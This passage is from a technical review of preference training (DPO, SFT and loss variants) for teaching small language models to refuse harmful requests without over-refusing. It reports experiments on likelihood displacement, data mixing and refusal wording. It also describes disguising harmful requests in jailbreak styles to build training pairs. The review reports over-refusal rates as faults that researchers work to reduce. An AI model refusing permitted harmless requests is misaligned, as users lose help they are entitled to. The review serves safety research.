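Refusals might have fallen less at a lower learning rate. The researchers used 5 × 10⁻⁶, the largest of five learning rates at which training remained stable and ten times the DPO rate that Lu, Tang and Cavallaro used for their 1-billion-parameter models.

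### Finding the pairs that do the damage

If similar answers cause displacement, a developer could look for them before training. Razin and colleagues propose a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. The model reads an answer and computes a list of numbers, like h above, before each word. Let a be the sum of these lists for the chosen answer and b the sum for the rejected one. Then

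CHES = a · b − a · a

Two identical answers score zero, and answers that put the model in very different internal states usually score well below zero. A much longer rejected answer can score above zero because it adds more terms to b. The researchers therefore corrected for length when they used the score to filter data.

In tests on general preference data unrelated to safety, the uncorrected score predicted how the probability of the chosen answers changed in OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. The higher the score of the training pairs, the further the probability fell, and with the lowest-scoring pairs it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, a measure suggested in earlier work, did not predict the falls. This makes sense for refusals, since two of them can share few words and still mean the same thing.

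The researchers then tried three remedies on the refusal data. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores, or added an SFT term to the loss that directly rewards the chosen answer, or replaced the models' own replies with "gold" ones that people had labelled. The results for Gemma-2B-IT were:

| Training | Average change in log-probability of chosen answers | Refusal rate |
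|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | Fell from 80.5% to 54.8% |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | Rose, by more than with the SFT term |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | Did not fall |

Filtering worked best, even though the chosen answers still lost a lot of probability. The SFT term prevented this loss but added fewer refusals. Llama showed the same pattern. Filtering appears to have helped mainly by changing which replies gained probability. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have lower scores, and in those pairs DPO trains the model away from the harmful answer.

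Filtering also discards a lot of data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept. The gold pairs did well without filtering, but that run used one-fifth the learning rate, so the better data may not be the only reason.

### Displacement without fewer refusals

In larger models, displacement has occurred alongside improved safety. *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) trained eight models, most of them with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on pairs from an existing safety dataset. In Gemma-2, the model for which it shows the probability of the chosen answers, that probability fell sharply under DPO. Yet across the models DPO was among the best methods at reducing harmful output. Its main faults were worse answers and more over-refusal, although displacement might be expected to reduce refusals.

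These results are compatible with those of Razin and colleagues, who distinguish benign from catastrophic displacement and attribute the catastrophic displacement in their refusal experiment to similarity between the paired answers. But the results do mean that a falling log-probability is poor evidence that refusals are falling. It is still unclear how often catastrophic displacement happens in small models, where the main evidence remains one experiment with Gemma-2B-IT.

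More recent work has added theory and measurements of displacement, but little about refusals. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) repeats the explanation based on similar answers and takes the Gemma-2B-IT case from Razin and colleagues. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked chosen answers that had become less likely in the first epoch. In one setting, 99.6% of them continued to become less likely in every epoch up to the fourth, compared with 35.6% in another.

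*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used a loss with an SFT term and found that the chosen answers mostly held steady. It did not test whether they would have fallen without that term.

The same paper summarises Ren and Sutherland's competing explanation of where the probability goes. They argue that the dominant effect in DPO is lowering the probability of rejected answers, which concentrates probability on whichever word was already most likely. The outcome would then depend on the model's existing tendencies as well as on the preference pairs. Gemma-2B-IT already tended to refuse and still refused less after training, so existing tendencies alone can't explain that case.

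Refusals can also fall after DPO simply because the training data includes refusals as rejected answers. In the Arabic experiment by Zbib and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate fell by almost 7 points, but half of the training pairs had a refusal as the rejected answer. DPO directly trained the model against those refusals, which alone could have lowered its refusal rate on harmful prompts.

### Good training scores and no refusals

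Menezes and colleagues tried DPO three times on their Portuguese models, and each time the models kept complying with harmful requests.

The researchers made the first two attempts on an earlier generation of the model and carried the results over without repeating the runs. The first attempt used pairs from the harmful part of an existing Portuguese dataset, none of them written by the model, and they report that training over-optimised without improving the model. The second paired the model's own harmful replies with good refusals. The third, on the current generation, used about 28,400 pairs from one outside source and further pairs from another. They report the same conclusion for the third attempt but give no rates.

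The second attempt is the best documented. A round of 24 steps barely changed the margin. A round of 153 steps at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ reached a training accuracy of about 1.0 and a reported margin of 1.03, but the model still refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests and apparently none of four requests from the training data. The researchers kept the LoRA matrices separate from the original weights for this check, so rounding during a merge could not have erased the change.

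Displacement can't be the cause, because the chosen refusals became more likely. Training software usually multiplies rewards and margins by β before reporting them. If that was done here, the reported chosen reward of +0.85 means that the average refusal gained 8.5 in log-probability, making it about 5,000 times as likely as before. The harmful answers lost about 1.8, and the margin m was 10.3.

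Menezes and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between scoring a text and writing one. During DPO, the model assigns a probability to each word of an existing refusal, given the correct words before it, which is called teacher forcing. When a user sends a request, the model has to begin the refusal itself. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, draws the same distinction between continuing a correct answer and writing one from the start.

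For example, suppose the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.1%, while a word like "Sure" has 90%. Training could triple the refusal word's probability, which adds 1.1 to the refusal's total log-probability. Later words could add another 7.4 as the model becomes better at finishing a refusal that has begun "I'm sorry, but". The whole refusal would then be about 5,000 times as likely, but the model would still begin one only 0.3% of the time, or never if it always picks the most likely word.

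This is plausible, but the training scores also have a simpler explanation. The usual software computes accuracy as the share of pairs with a positive margin, and a pair can have a positive margin while its harmful answer is still more likely than its refusal. The model generated the harmful answers itself, so before training they were probably much more likely than the refusals, and a relative shift of e^10.3 towards the refusals may not have been enough to make them the more likely answers.

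*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that DPO steadily reduced the loss and increased the margin in GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and the larger Llama 2-7B, using a general dataset of helpful and harmless answers. But by the time overfitting began, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model initially ordered wrongly. Most of the gain came from pairs that the model had already ordered correctly.

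If the order never reversed in the Portuguese model, the harmful answers in its training pairs would still be more likely than the refusals. If the first word was the obstacle, the complete refusals might have become more likely than the harmful answers while the refusals' first words remained unlikely. Both explanations could be true at once, and the training scores alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

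A margin has no maximum, so the reported value of 1.03 is not "perfect", as Menezes and colleagues describe it. At that value, the loss is about 0.31 and each pair still has about half its initial weight. More steps or a higher learning rate could have moved the model further, so the result is better evidence about this run than about DPO in general.

They also suggest that DPO fails in this way when a model is strongly inclined to comply and the dataset is small. The third attempt, with 28,400 pairs from one source alone, fits poorly with the suggestion about dataset size. As for the inclination to comply, DPO sharply reduced harmful output in the larger models that Cherednichenko and Klypa had first trained only on general instructions. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites earlier theoretical work that found that DPO depends strongly on the SFT model it starts from, but no experiment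 on the Portuguese models varied that model.

The test also used only 16 prompts. If the true refusal rate had risen to 10%, a test of that size would still show no refusals almost one time in five. Sixteen prompts are enough to rule out that the model refuses most harmful requests, but too few to rule out a slight improvement. Lack of capacity is unlikely to be the cause, since SFT on refusals later taught the current model to refuse nearly all harmful requests.

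### What to check during training

The two failures have little in common besides a falling loss.

| | Gemma-2B-IT | Manacá, second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | Refused 80.5% | Mostly complied |
| Typical pair | Two refusals | A refusal and a harmful answer |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Change in log-probability of the chosen answers | −59.2 | About +8.5 |
| After DPO | Refused 54.8% | Refused 0 of 16 |

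Plotting the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers separately would have revealed a problem with Gemma-2B-IT, because the chosen answers became less likely while the margin grew. It would have revealed nothing wrong with Manacá, where the chosen answers became more likely. The plot would also have wrongly suggested a problem in the filtered run, where refusals increased. For Manacá, comparing the raw log-probabilities within each pair, without the reference model, would show whether the refusal ever became more likely than the harmful answer.

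Another check that takes little compute is to measure the total probability of the common first words of a refusal on held-out harmful prompts. If it rises from 0.1% to 3%, the training is having an effect, even though the model's visible answers haven't changed yet. If it stays at 0.1% while the margin grows, more of the same training is unlikely to help. This check misses refusals with unusual openings, and it counts replies that start by refusing and then comply as refusals.

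Only generated answers show both failures directly. The developer can test the model on the same held-out harmful prompts at several points in training and count refusals, harmful answers and evasive answers separately. With 100 prompts, a fall in refusals as large as Gemma-2B-IT's would be about four times the standard error, but detecting a fall of 5 percentage points would take closer to 1,000 prompts. Counting evasive answers separately matters because DPO can also break the model. When Cherednichenko and Klypa lowered β to 0.01 for Llama-3.1, the quality of its answers collapsed, and its attack success rate was no longer a measure of safety.

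Developers can catch this problem before training by counting the pairs in which both replies are refusals. The count takes almost no extra work, because anyone who builds pairs from a model's own replies already has to label each reply as a refusal or non-refusal.

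## Preference data, starting model and the order of training

Preference pairs make the model more likely to refuse when they rank a refusal above a harmful answer, and more likely to help when they rank a useful answer above a needless refusal. When both responses in a pair are refusals, the pair ranks only their wording, and training on many such pairs made Gemma-2B-IT refuse less. The result also depends on what the model could do before DPO, especially whether SFT had already taught it to write refusals.

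### The balance of refusing and helping

Suppose that harmful requests make up a share q of the pairs, always with the refusal chosen, and that harmless requests make up the rest, always with the refusal rejected. Suppose also that the model cannot tell the two groups apart. It can then only move the log-odds of refusing by the same amount s on every prompt, which adds s to the margin on the harmful pairs and subtracts s on the harmless ones. The average loss is

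−q · log σ(βs) − (1 − q) · log σ(−βs)

and it is lowest at

s = log( q / (1 − q) ) / β

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless pairs, s is zero. With 60% harmful pairs and β = 0.1, s is about 4, which would raise a refusal probability of 10% to 87%. SFT on the same prompts and chosen answers would make this model refuse 60% of the time, because the best fit it could reach is to match the share of refusals in the data. With a small β, DPO is therefore more sensitive to an imbalance than SFT, at least if training runs long enough. Real models can tell many harmful prompts from harmless ones, and short runs stop well before this limit, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

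In the Hausa experiment in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, SFT on data that was nearly all about harm made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model refuse more harmless prompts. The researchers built 10,000 training examples from prompts in six categories of harm. SFT on the 3,000 examples that people had corrected by hand raised the false refusal rate from 9.6% to 40.5%. When the researchers added the other 7,000 examples, which were uncorrected machine translations, the rate rose to only 24.5%, although these prompts also came from the harm categories. They attribute the lower rate to more varied wording, so variety in the data matters as well as the balance between refusing and helping.

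The same 7,000 examples made no difference to false refusals when the researchers used them as DPO pairs. They attribute this to the pairs contrasting two safe answers of different quality. Machine translation tends to soften harmful language, so a rejected answer can become safe while keeping its label. Editors had restored the harmful content of the rejected answers only in the corrected set.

### Mixing in ordinary instructions

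Menezes and colleagues give the most detailed account of balancing the data for a small model, though it concerns SFT. After their attempts at DPO failed, they trained their Portuguese model directly on refusals, mixed with helpful answers to harmless requests and general instruction data. They needed three versions, which they tested on 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts.

| Version | Refusals | Helpful answers | General examples | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
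|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 16 of 16 | 17 of 34 |
| v3 | 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 34 |
| v4 | 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

For v2, the researchers greatly increased the number of refusals but added nothing else. The general examples stayed at 200, so their share of the mix fell from about 49% to under 11%. As a result, the model refused half of the harmless prompts.

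They followed this up with a controlled scan. They kept the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers of v4 and trained six models with different shares of general data, from 10% to 60%. The results for five of them were:

| General data in the mix | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% (16 of 16) | 32.4% (11 of 34) |
| 30% | 100% (16 of 16) | 14.7% (5 of 34) |
| 40% | 93.8% (15 of 16) | 8.8% (3 of 34) |
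| 50% | 87.5% (14 of 16) | 5.9% (2 of 34) |
| 60% | 93.8% (15 of 16) | 11.8% (4 of 34) |

The fall in over-refusal from 11 prompts to 2 is unlikely to be an accident of which prompts were in the test. The rise at 60% could be, since it is only two prompts. Menezes and colleagues take it somewhat seriously because it appeared in both of their groups of harmless prompts, but that can mean as little as one extra refusal in each. Their v4 model, which had almost the same mix as the 50% model, also refused 4 of 34, so two nearly identical mixes differed by as much as the apparent rise.

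The dip in refusals of harmful requests at general-data shares of 40% and above amounts to one or two prompts out of 16, and each point in the scan comes from a single training run. The researchers recommend a share of 40% and call the finding exploratory. Because the other ingredients were fixed, raising the share from 10% to 60% also increased the whole set from about 2,000 examples to about 4,500, so a model trained for the same three epochs takes more than twice as many steps. Some of the effect could come from the additional training on ordinary instructions rather than from their proportion.

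The researchers had already chosen v4 as their final model, and its larger test is more reliable. In that test, v4 refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. The researchers read the six replies to harmful requests that an automatic count had not marked as refusals. They found that four were refusals in unusual words and only one was a real failure, which puts the harmful output rate at about 0.5%.

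*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* gives the opposite advice for DPO, that developers should avoid mixing safe data with the unsafe samples. Its four models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, had already been through instruction training and DPO at the companies that made them, so they did not need to learn how to answer ordinary questions. In most of them, over-refusal stayed fairly stable during short DPO runs. But when the researchers extended the data for Llama-3.1-8B to 50,000 examples, it refused up to 35% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench and 70% of those in its hard subset. They counted refusals by keywords, a rough method, but counting errors are unlikely to explain such a large increase. Leaving out harmless prompts therefore seems tolerable in a short run on a model that already answers well, but risky in a long one. A small model fresh from pretraining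 has not yet learned to answer ordinary questions helpfully.

### Hard examples

General data teaches the model to answer ordinary requests, but the harmless requests that it wrongly refuses are often unusual. The third version of the Portuguese model still declined some requests for advice on helping a friend in crisis, where a refusal can do harm. Menezes and colleagues therefore nearly doubled the helpful answers and repeated good examples of crisis support. Between v3 and v4, needless refusals fell from 8 to 4, and refusals of harmful requests did not fall. With the same change at a low share of general data, needless refusals also fell, from 17 (v2) to 11 (the 10% model in the scan). Both comparisons rely on single runs with few prompts.

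Harmless prompts about sensitive topics, paired with helpful answers, are useful because they stop the topic from reliably predicting a refusal. If every training prompt that mentions suicide ends in a refusal, the model can fit the data by refusing whenever the word appears. That no longer works if the data also includes a helpful answer to someone worried about a friend. Lu, Xu and colleagues used the same idea when they gave their models 250 harmless but toxic-looking prompts before refusal training.

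Harmful requests can be hard too, if their wording gets past a model that would refuse the plain version. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting* collected 2,949 dangerous requests and disguised each in 20 jailbreak styles, such as asking about the past or wrapping the request in a story. For each model, it kept only the training prompts that the model answered unsafely. The unsafe answer became the rejected one, and a safe answer from another model became the chosen one. This left 2,153 to 6,410 pairs per model.

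This selection suits DPO because the rejected answer is one that the model gives, so making it less likely should change what users see. If the rejected answer is an artificial harmful one that the model would never have written, the model can increase its margin against that answer without changing its behaviour.

DPO on these pairs reduced attack success by 10% to 30% on topics and jailbreak styles that the researchers had kept out of training. Most of the gain came within the first 2,000 pairs, except in Qwen-2.5-7B, which kept improving steadily with more data. The researchers also varied the number of jailbreak styles from 1 to 12 and the number of topics from 1 to 6. More variety helped in some cases, but the number of pairs mattered more.

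A training run on that scale cost about $3 for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. A smaller model would cost less to train, but the study doesn't show that 2,000 pairs would be enough for one. Menezes and colleagues used more than ten times as many in one of their failed DPO attempts. Those pairs came from outside sources, and their model mostly complied with harmful requests, whereas the Llama and Qwen models could already refuse and only needed to learn to refuse requests disguised in more ways.

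### Who writes the refusal

In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a chat model with 1.9 billion parameters (excluding word embeddings) from the Chinese video company Bilibili. After SFT, they trained it with DPO for one epoch (β = 0.1) on over 100,000 preference pairs for writing, instruction following and safety. For the chosen responses in the safety pairs, they compared refusals written by people with refusals the model generated when a system prompt instructed it to refuse.

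They chose the model's own refusals because the human-written ones made the model refuse too often and caused catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before training. They explain this in terms of perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives each word. For example, a text has a perplexity of 2 if every word has a probability of 0.5, and 20 if every word has a probability of 0.05.

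A short calculation makes the explanation plausible. When training raises the log-probability of a word, the gradient on that word's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the word. This factor is 0.5 for each word of the familiar text and 0.95 for each word of the unfamiliar one. An unfamiliar refusal therefore changes the parameters more throughout, and much of that change teaches the model somebody else's phrasing. If the model wrote the refusal itself under a system prompt that is then removed, the text is unexpected mainly at the start, where the model either refuses or complies, so more of the training goes into that choice.

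The evidence for this explanation is limited. Li and colleagues give no refusal or over-refusal rates for either source, so the size of the difference is unknown. Their scores for the finished model suggest that it lost little general ability. Its average on an internal test rose from 2.295 to 2.318 out of 3 during DPO, with a gain in writing and a small loss in knowledge. Razin and colleagues got good results with refusals from outside the model, but that result covers only harmful requests, and Li and colleagues saw the damage in over-refusal.

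Their example pair suggests a second difference between the two sources. Both refusals respond to a question about how to create a harmful computer virus. The human-written one apologises, says that it cannot answer for now and invites another question, which would fit any request. The self-written one is specific to the prompt, as it begins by declining to give steps for making computer viruses. Perplexity may therefore explain only part of the result.

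### The wording of refusals

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested the wording of refusals separately from their authorship. They trained four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by SFT on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. The harmful requests stayed the same in every run, but a larger model rewrote the refusals to give a standard apology such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", the reasons for refusing, or both. In a further version, the reasons named what the user had asked for.

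The table shows over-refusal (including partial and overcautious answers) on the safe questions of XSTest, and harmful output on a set of plainly malicious instructions.

| Form of the training refusals | Over-refusal, Llama-3.1-8B / Mistral-7B | Harmful output, Llama-3.1-8B / Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Apology, then reasons | 61% / 51% | 2% / 0% |
| Apology only | 52% / 44% | 2% / 1% |
| Reasons only | 29% / 25% | 6% / 6% |
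| Reasons that name the request | 20% / 17% | 5% / 8% |

Dropping the apology halved over-refusal, and naming the request reduced it further. Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable across the versions. On four tests with jailbreak prompts, they found no consistent loss of safety from training on reasons alone. On the malicious instructions, however, Mistral's harmful output rose from zero to 8%.

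The refusing words explain only part of the effect. In another run, Kim and Kim put the phrase "Thank you for asking!" before every set of reasons, and Llama's over-refusal rose from 29% to 56%, although the phrase refuses nothing. When they used 15 different refusal openings instead, over-refusal was 45%, compared with 61% for the original openings. A fixed opening seems to give the model an easy rule, because the same few words follow whenever a prompt looks dangerous and the model can predict them from the prompt's surface features. A reason that mentions counterfeiting is harder to predict without reading what the user wants.

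They also added the standard refusal only to training replies whose prompts contained a chosen word. Llama's compliance with 50 harmless questions containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72% when that was the chosen word, but was 88 to 90% when other words were chosen. The result for "money" was less clear, because compliance with questions containing "money" fell whichever word was chosen.

A reply that only gives reasons still withholds what the user asked for, so a judge that classifies replies by what they do would count it as a refusal. A program that searches for "I cannot" would miss it and overstate harmful output. The experiments do not show whether wording affects DPO in the same way. It might, because the chosen refusals in DPO also repeat their openings, but DPO also trains on rejected answers, which SFT does not use.

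### SFT before DPO

*Post-Training Alignment Against Prompt Injection*, an autumn 2025 course project at UC San Diego by Sawant, Bartakke and colleagues, compared the two kinds of training directly on two models of similar size. Llama-3.2-3B was a base model with no instruction training, while Qwen3-4B was an instruct model, already trained to follow instructions. The students trained both with LoRA on the same pool of 20,000 pairs. Half of the pairs had a harmful prompt, with a refusal chosen over an artificial reply such as "Sure, here's how you can". The other half had a harmless prompt, with a helpful answer chosen over an artificial refusal. For the two-stage version, the students used one half of the pool for SFT and the other for DPO, with the SFT model as the reference.

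They tested the results on 620 harmful and 326 harmless prompts, with a larger model as the judge.

| Model and training | Harmful output | Refused | Evasive | Harmless: helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 39.5% | 6.6% | 53.9% | 17.5% |
| SFT | 42.4% | 31.9% | 25.6% | 54.3% |
| DPO | 39.2% | 12.1% | 48.7% | 62.6% |
| SFT, then DPO | 29.7% | 36.5% | 33.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 9.0% | 25.6% | 65.3% | 37.4% |
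| SFT | 7.9% | 33.4% | 58.7% | 46.0% |
| DPO | 8.9% | 21.8% | 69.4% | 40.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 2.7% | 75.8% | 21.5% | 72.4% |

Harmful output clearly fell in both models only when the two stages were combined. In Llama, SFT alone turned many evasive replies into refusals but didn't prevent harmful ones. DPO alone improved Llama's answers to harmless prompts the most but hardly taught it to refuse. In Qwen, one stage alone lowered the refusal rate, yet both together raised it to 75.8%, a far larger increase than the sum of their separate effects. The amount of data can't explain this, because the two-stage Qwen model was trained on the same pool of 20,000 examples and saw each half only once.

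Sawant and colleagues attribute the weakness of DPO alone to the reference model. DPO measures change from its starting model, and one that already refuses and answers sensibly is a better start than one that does neither. The artificial rejected replies may also contribute. A base model rarely writes either "Sure, here's how you can" or "I cannot assist with that", so making these phrases less likely increases the margin without much changing what the model does write. After SFT, the paired replies are closer to what the model would write. The learning rate may also explain the weakness, since it was 20 times higher for SFT than for DPO, and the DPO-only models may not have changed enough.

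The figures for harmless prompts overstate over-refusal, because the judge had only two labels, helpful answer and over-refusal, and counted every unhelpful response as over-refusal. The untrained Llama was recorded as over-refusing 82.5% of the time, although it had not been trained to refuse. For example, when a prompt asked for healthy alternatives to chocolate, it produced a string of unrelated instructions, which the judge labelled an over-refusal. Most of the apparent fall in over-refusal therefore comes from the base model learning to answer questions.

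Qwen's figures have the same problem, which is more surprising in an instruct model. When a prompt asked for three programming languages "commonly used for mobile app", the untrained Qwen replied with the missing word "development" and stopped. It seems to have continued the text instead of answering the user, which suggests that the students left out the chat format it was trained on. Format had a large effect on an early version of Menezes and colleagues' model. With unfamiliar chat formats, the average probability of the words it wrote fell from 0.66 to 0.35, and it answered a question about photosynthesis by writing about a photograph.

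If Qwen had no chat format, the untrained row in the table does not describe the model people normally use, and part of the improvement came from restoring an ability it already had. The refusals after both stages also show signs of a missing chat format. In one example, the model completes the harmful sentence from the prompt, then apologises and declines. The comparison between the training methods is still informative because all were tested under the same conditions, but the starting point is too unusual to show how much Qwen with its usual chat format would gain.

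In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, Pant (2025) ran the same four versions on OPT-350M, which is about a tenth the size. The training data was a large public set of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Pant tested the models on 50 prompts of each kind and scored the replies with a separate reward model, choosing the cut-offs after looking at samples.

| OPT-350M | Untrained | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
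|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts: harmless reply | 42% | 48% | 36% | 44% |
| Ordinary prompts: helpful reply | 22% | 56% | 46% | 66% |

The gain in helpfulness is large enough to take seriously, but the differences in harmlessness are too small, since the widest gap, between SFT and DPO, is six prompts out of 50. According to the paper's abstract, the two-stage model was the best on every measure, but in the results SFT alone has a higher harmlessness rate. The two-stage model's average score on the harmful prompts was slightly lower than even the untrained model's.

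Pant gives three possible reasons why DPO did badly here. DPO ran for one epoch with LoRA, while SFT ran for two. In many of the pairs about harmful requests, the chosen answer looked as harmful as the rejected one, so preferring it could not teach the model to refuse. The untrained model also often gave empty or irrelevant replies, which could look safer than a fluent harmful answer.

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* reports that DPO after SFT in Hausa reduced false refusals to 11% and led the model to refuse every harmful prompt, but the paper's example replies undermine the second result. The judge labelled each reply to a harmful prompt only as safe or unsafe, and the researchers counted every safe reply as a refusal. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the model after SFT told the user not to. After DPO, it wrote confused sentences about the shop's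 history, which counted as a refusal even though they didn't contain one. Under a scheme with three labels, this would be an evasive answer.

The DPO models had gone back to behaving almost exactly like the untrained model. The table compares the untrained model with the DPO version trained only on corrected data.

| | Untrained | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts: judged safe | 100% | 100% | 100% |
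| Harmless prompts: false refusals | 9.6% | 40.5% | 11.0% |
| Harmless prompts: helpfulness score | 0.256 | 0.180 | 0.255 |
| Harmful prompts: language quality score | 0.021 | 0.238 | 0.023 |

Some replies were also nearly identical, and both the untrained and the DPO models answered in Chinese when asked a harmless question about a local food. The researchers attribute the loss of quality to the DPO loss, which does not reward fluent language. That would explain some deterioration, but not such a close return to the starting point. Either the DPO stage undid the SFT almost completely, or the changes from SFT were missing when the DPO models were trained or tested. In either case, the fall in false refusals is poor evidence that DPO taught the model when to refuse.

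SFT before DPO is therefore a reasonably well-supported way to teach a small model to write refusals and useful answers. It is less certain how much DPO then adds. It added a lot in the UC San Diego project, at least under its unusual test conditions, but in the Arabic experiment by Zbib and colleagues it made Qwen2.5-3B refuse fewer requests of every kind. The Portuguese model reached its 97.2% without DPO, so a developer whose model refuses well after SFT should add DPO only to fix a specific fault.

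### Size, family and earlier training

After the same two training stages, Llama-3.2-3B still gave harmful answers to 29.7% of the test prompts, compared with only 2.7% for Qwen3-4B. Sawant and colleagues conclude that a weaker starting model limits what this kind of training can do. But the models differ in several ways. They come from different families, only Qwen had prior instruction training, and Llama was trained for more epochs in both stages. They also differ in size, though this is probably the least important difference.

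*Efficient Safety Retrofitting* allows a better comparison, because it tested a small and a large instruction-tuned model from each of two families. Before the additional DPO, the larger models were clearly safer. During training, family mattered more than size. After 1,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B had become safer than Qwen-2.5-72B, which is nine times as large. The researchers used a learning rate ten times higher and a batch eight times larger for the big models, so the comparison between sizes is flawed. The comparison between families avoids this problem because models of similar size had the same settings.

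The models that learned to refuse most quickly also began to refuse harmless prompts. Both Llama models eventually refused many of these, the larger one with under 4,000 preference pairs and the smaller one with tens of thousands. Qwen-2.5-72B kept a stable over-refusal rate even with 100,000 pairs. A developer who switches to a model that responds more strongly to safety training will therefore probably need less of it, and has more reason to watch for over-refusal.

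"Family" stands for everything the developers did before releasing the model, including their choice of pretraining text, instruction data and any earlier preference training, so naming the family does not explain why models differ. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* reports that the companies' published descriptions do not account for the difference between Llama and Qwen.

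Among experiments on small models, the one by Lu, Tang and Cavallaro comes closest to isolating the effect of earlier training. Their two copies of a 1-billion-parameter model differed only in the text used at the end of pretraining, yet identical SFT and DPO reduced refusals by different amounts. Model size can't explain this difference, so two models with the same name and parameter count could respond differently to the same preference pairs.

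The effect of size alone is harder to isolate. Zbib and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on the same Arabic data, and after DPO the 3-billion-parameter version was 3 to 4 percentage points worse than the 7-billion one on both rates. The gap is modest and comes from one random seed. The studies of models below 3 billion parameters each use a single size, with their own data and tests. A small model can still have a high refusal rate, since the Portuguese model has 1.7 billion parameters and refuses nearly everything harmful in its test.

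Two models with the same refusal rate can also refuse different prompts. The final Portuguese model and Tucano2-qwen, whose pretraining took about 850 times as much computation, each refused 17 of the same 184 harmless prompts, but Menezes and colleagues found no prompt that both refused. Additional training examples chosen to correct one model's needless refusals would therefore have missed all of the other's.

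## Variants of the DPO objective

Two features of the DPO loss cause much of the trouble in small models. The loss keeps falling however large the margin between the preferred and rejected answers gets, and it depends only on that margin, so both answers can become less probable. Researchers have proposed many replacements for the loss, most of which take only a few lines of new code. Tests of these replacements on small models have mostly measured harmful output and much less often over-refusal.

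To make the formulas easier to compare, let g_w be the change in the chosen answer's log-probability since the start of training, log[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ], and let g_l be the same for the rejected answer. The margin is m = g_w − g_l, and the standard DPO loss is −log σ(βm).

### How far to push each pair

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), proposed by Azar and colleagues, gives the margin a target:

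L = ( m − 1/(2β) )²

With β = 0.1, the target gap between the two answers is 5. Training widens the gap when it is below the target and narrows it when it is above. Narrowing the gap can make a harmful answer more likely.

IPO should be less sensitive than DPO to an imbalance between refusing and helping. In the earlier example, where 60% of the pairs favour refusing and the model cannot tell the prompts apart, DPO raises the probability of refusal from 10% to 87%. The IPO loss is lowest when the log-odds of refusal shift by (2q − 1)/(2β), where q is the share of pairs that favour refusing. In this example the shift is 1, which raises the probability only to 23%. If every pair favours refusing, the IPO shift is 5, while the DPO shift has no limit.

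The same limit could leave the rate of harmful output high. If a harmful answer starts out e^20 times as probable as the refusal, it is still e^15 times as probable when the pair reaches its target.

Two other variants were designed for data in which a share ε of the labels is wrong. Conservative DPO (cDPO) uses

L = −(1 − ε) log σ(βm) − ε log σ(−βm)

With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 22. Robust DPO (rDPO) changes a sign and rescales the result:

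L = [ −(1 − ε) log σ(βm) + ε log σ(−βm) ] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this recovers the loss that correct labels would have given. It also keeps the push on a pair from fading to zero. With ε = 0.1, the push starts at 0.625, compared with 0.5 for DPO, and stays above 0.125 at any margin.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, compared these losses on two small models with no earlier safety training. They trained for one epoch at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ on 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with separate ratings for helpfulness and safety. The table shows harmful output on 798 test prompts from the same dataset.

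| Loss | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.3% | 66.8% |
| cDPO | 60.3% | 25.4% |
| IPO | 61.7% | 11.8% |
| DPO | 57.1% | 11.3% |
| rDPO | 57.8% | 4.1% |
| Dr.DPO | 17.0% | 2.4% |
| CompassDPO | 13.0% | 1.6% |

In Llama, harmful output was lower with losses that pushed preferred and rejected replies apart more persistently, falling from cDPO to DPO to rDPO. IPO did about as well as DPO, perhaps because the run was too short for many pairs to reach IPO's target. In Pythia, the four losses gave similar results. A second judge model ranked the losses in the same order for Llama but in a different order for Pythia. It rated only 27% of the untrained Pythia's replies as harmful, so the absolute rates of harmful output are uncertain.

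Dr.DPO and CompassDPO reduce the influence of pairs that the model orders badly, on the theory that many of these have wrong labels. With the setting used here, the Dr.DPO loss for a batch is minus the logarithm of the average σ(βm), which gives such pairs less weight than DPO does. Dr.DPO's large advantage over DPO on Pythia is surprising, because the two losses have the same gradient at the start of training.

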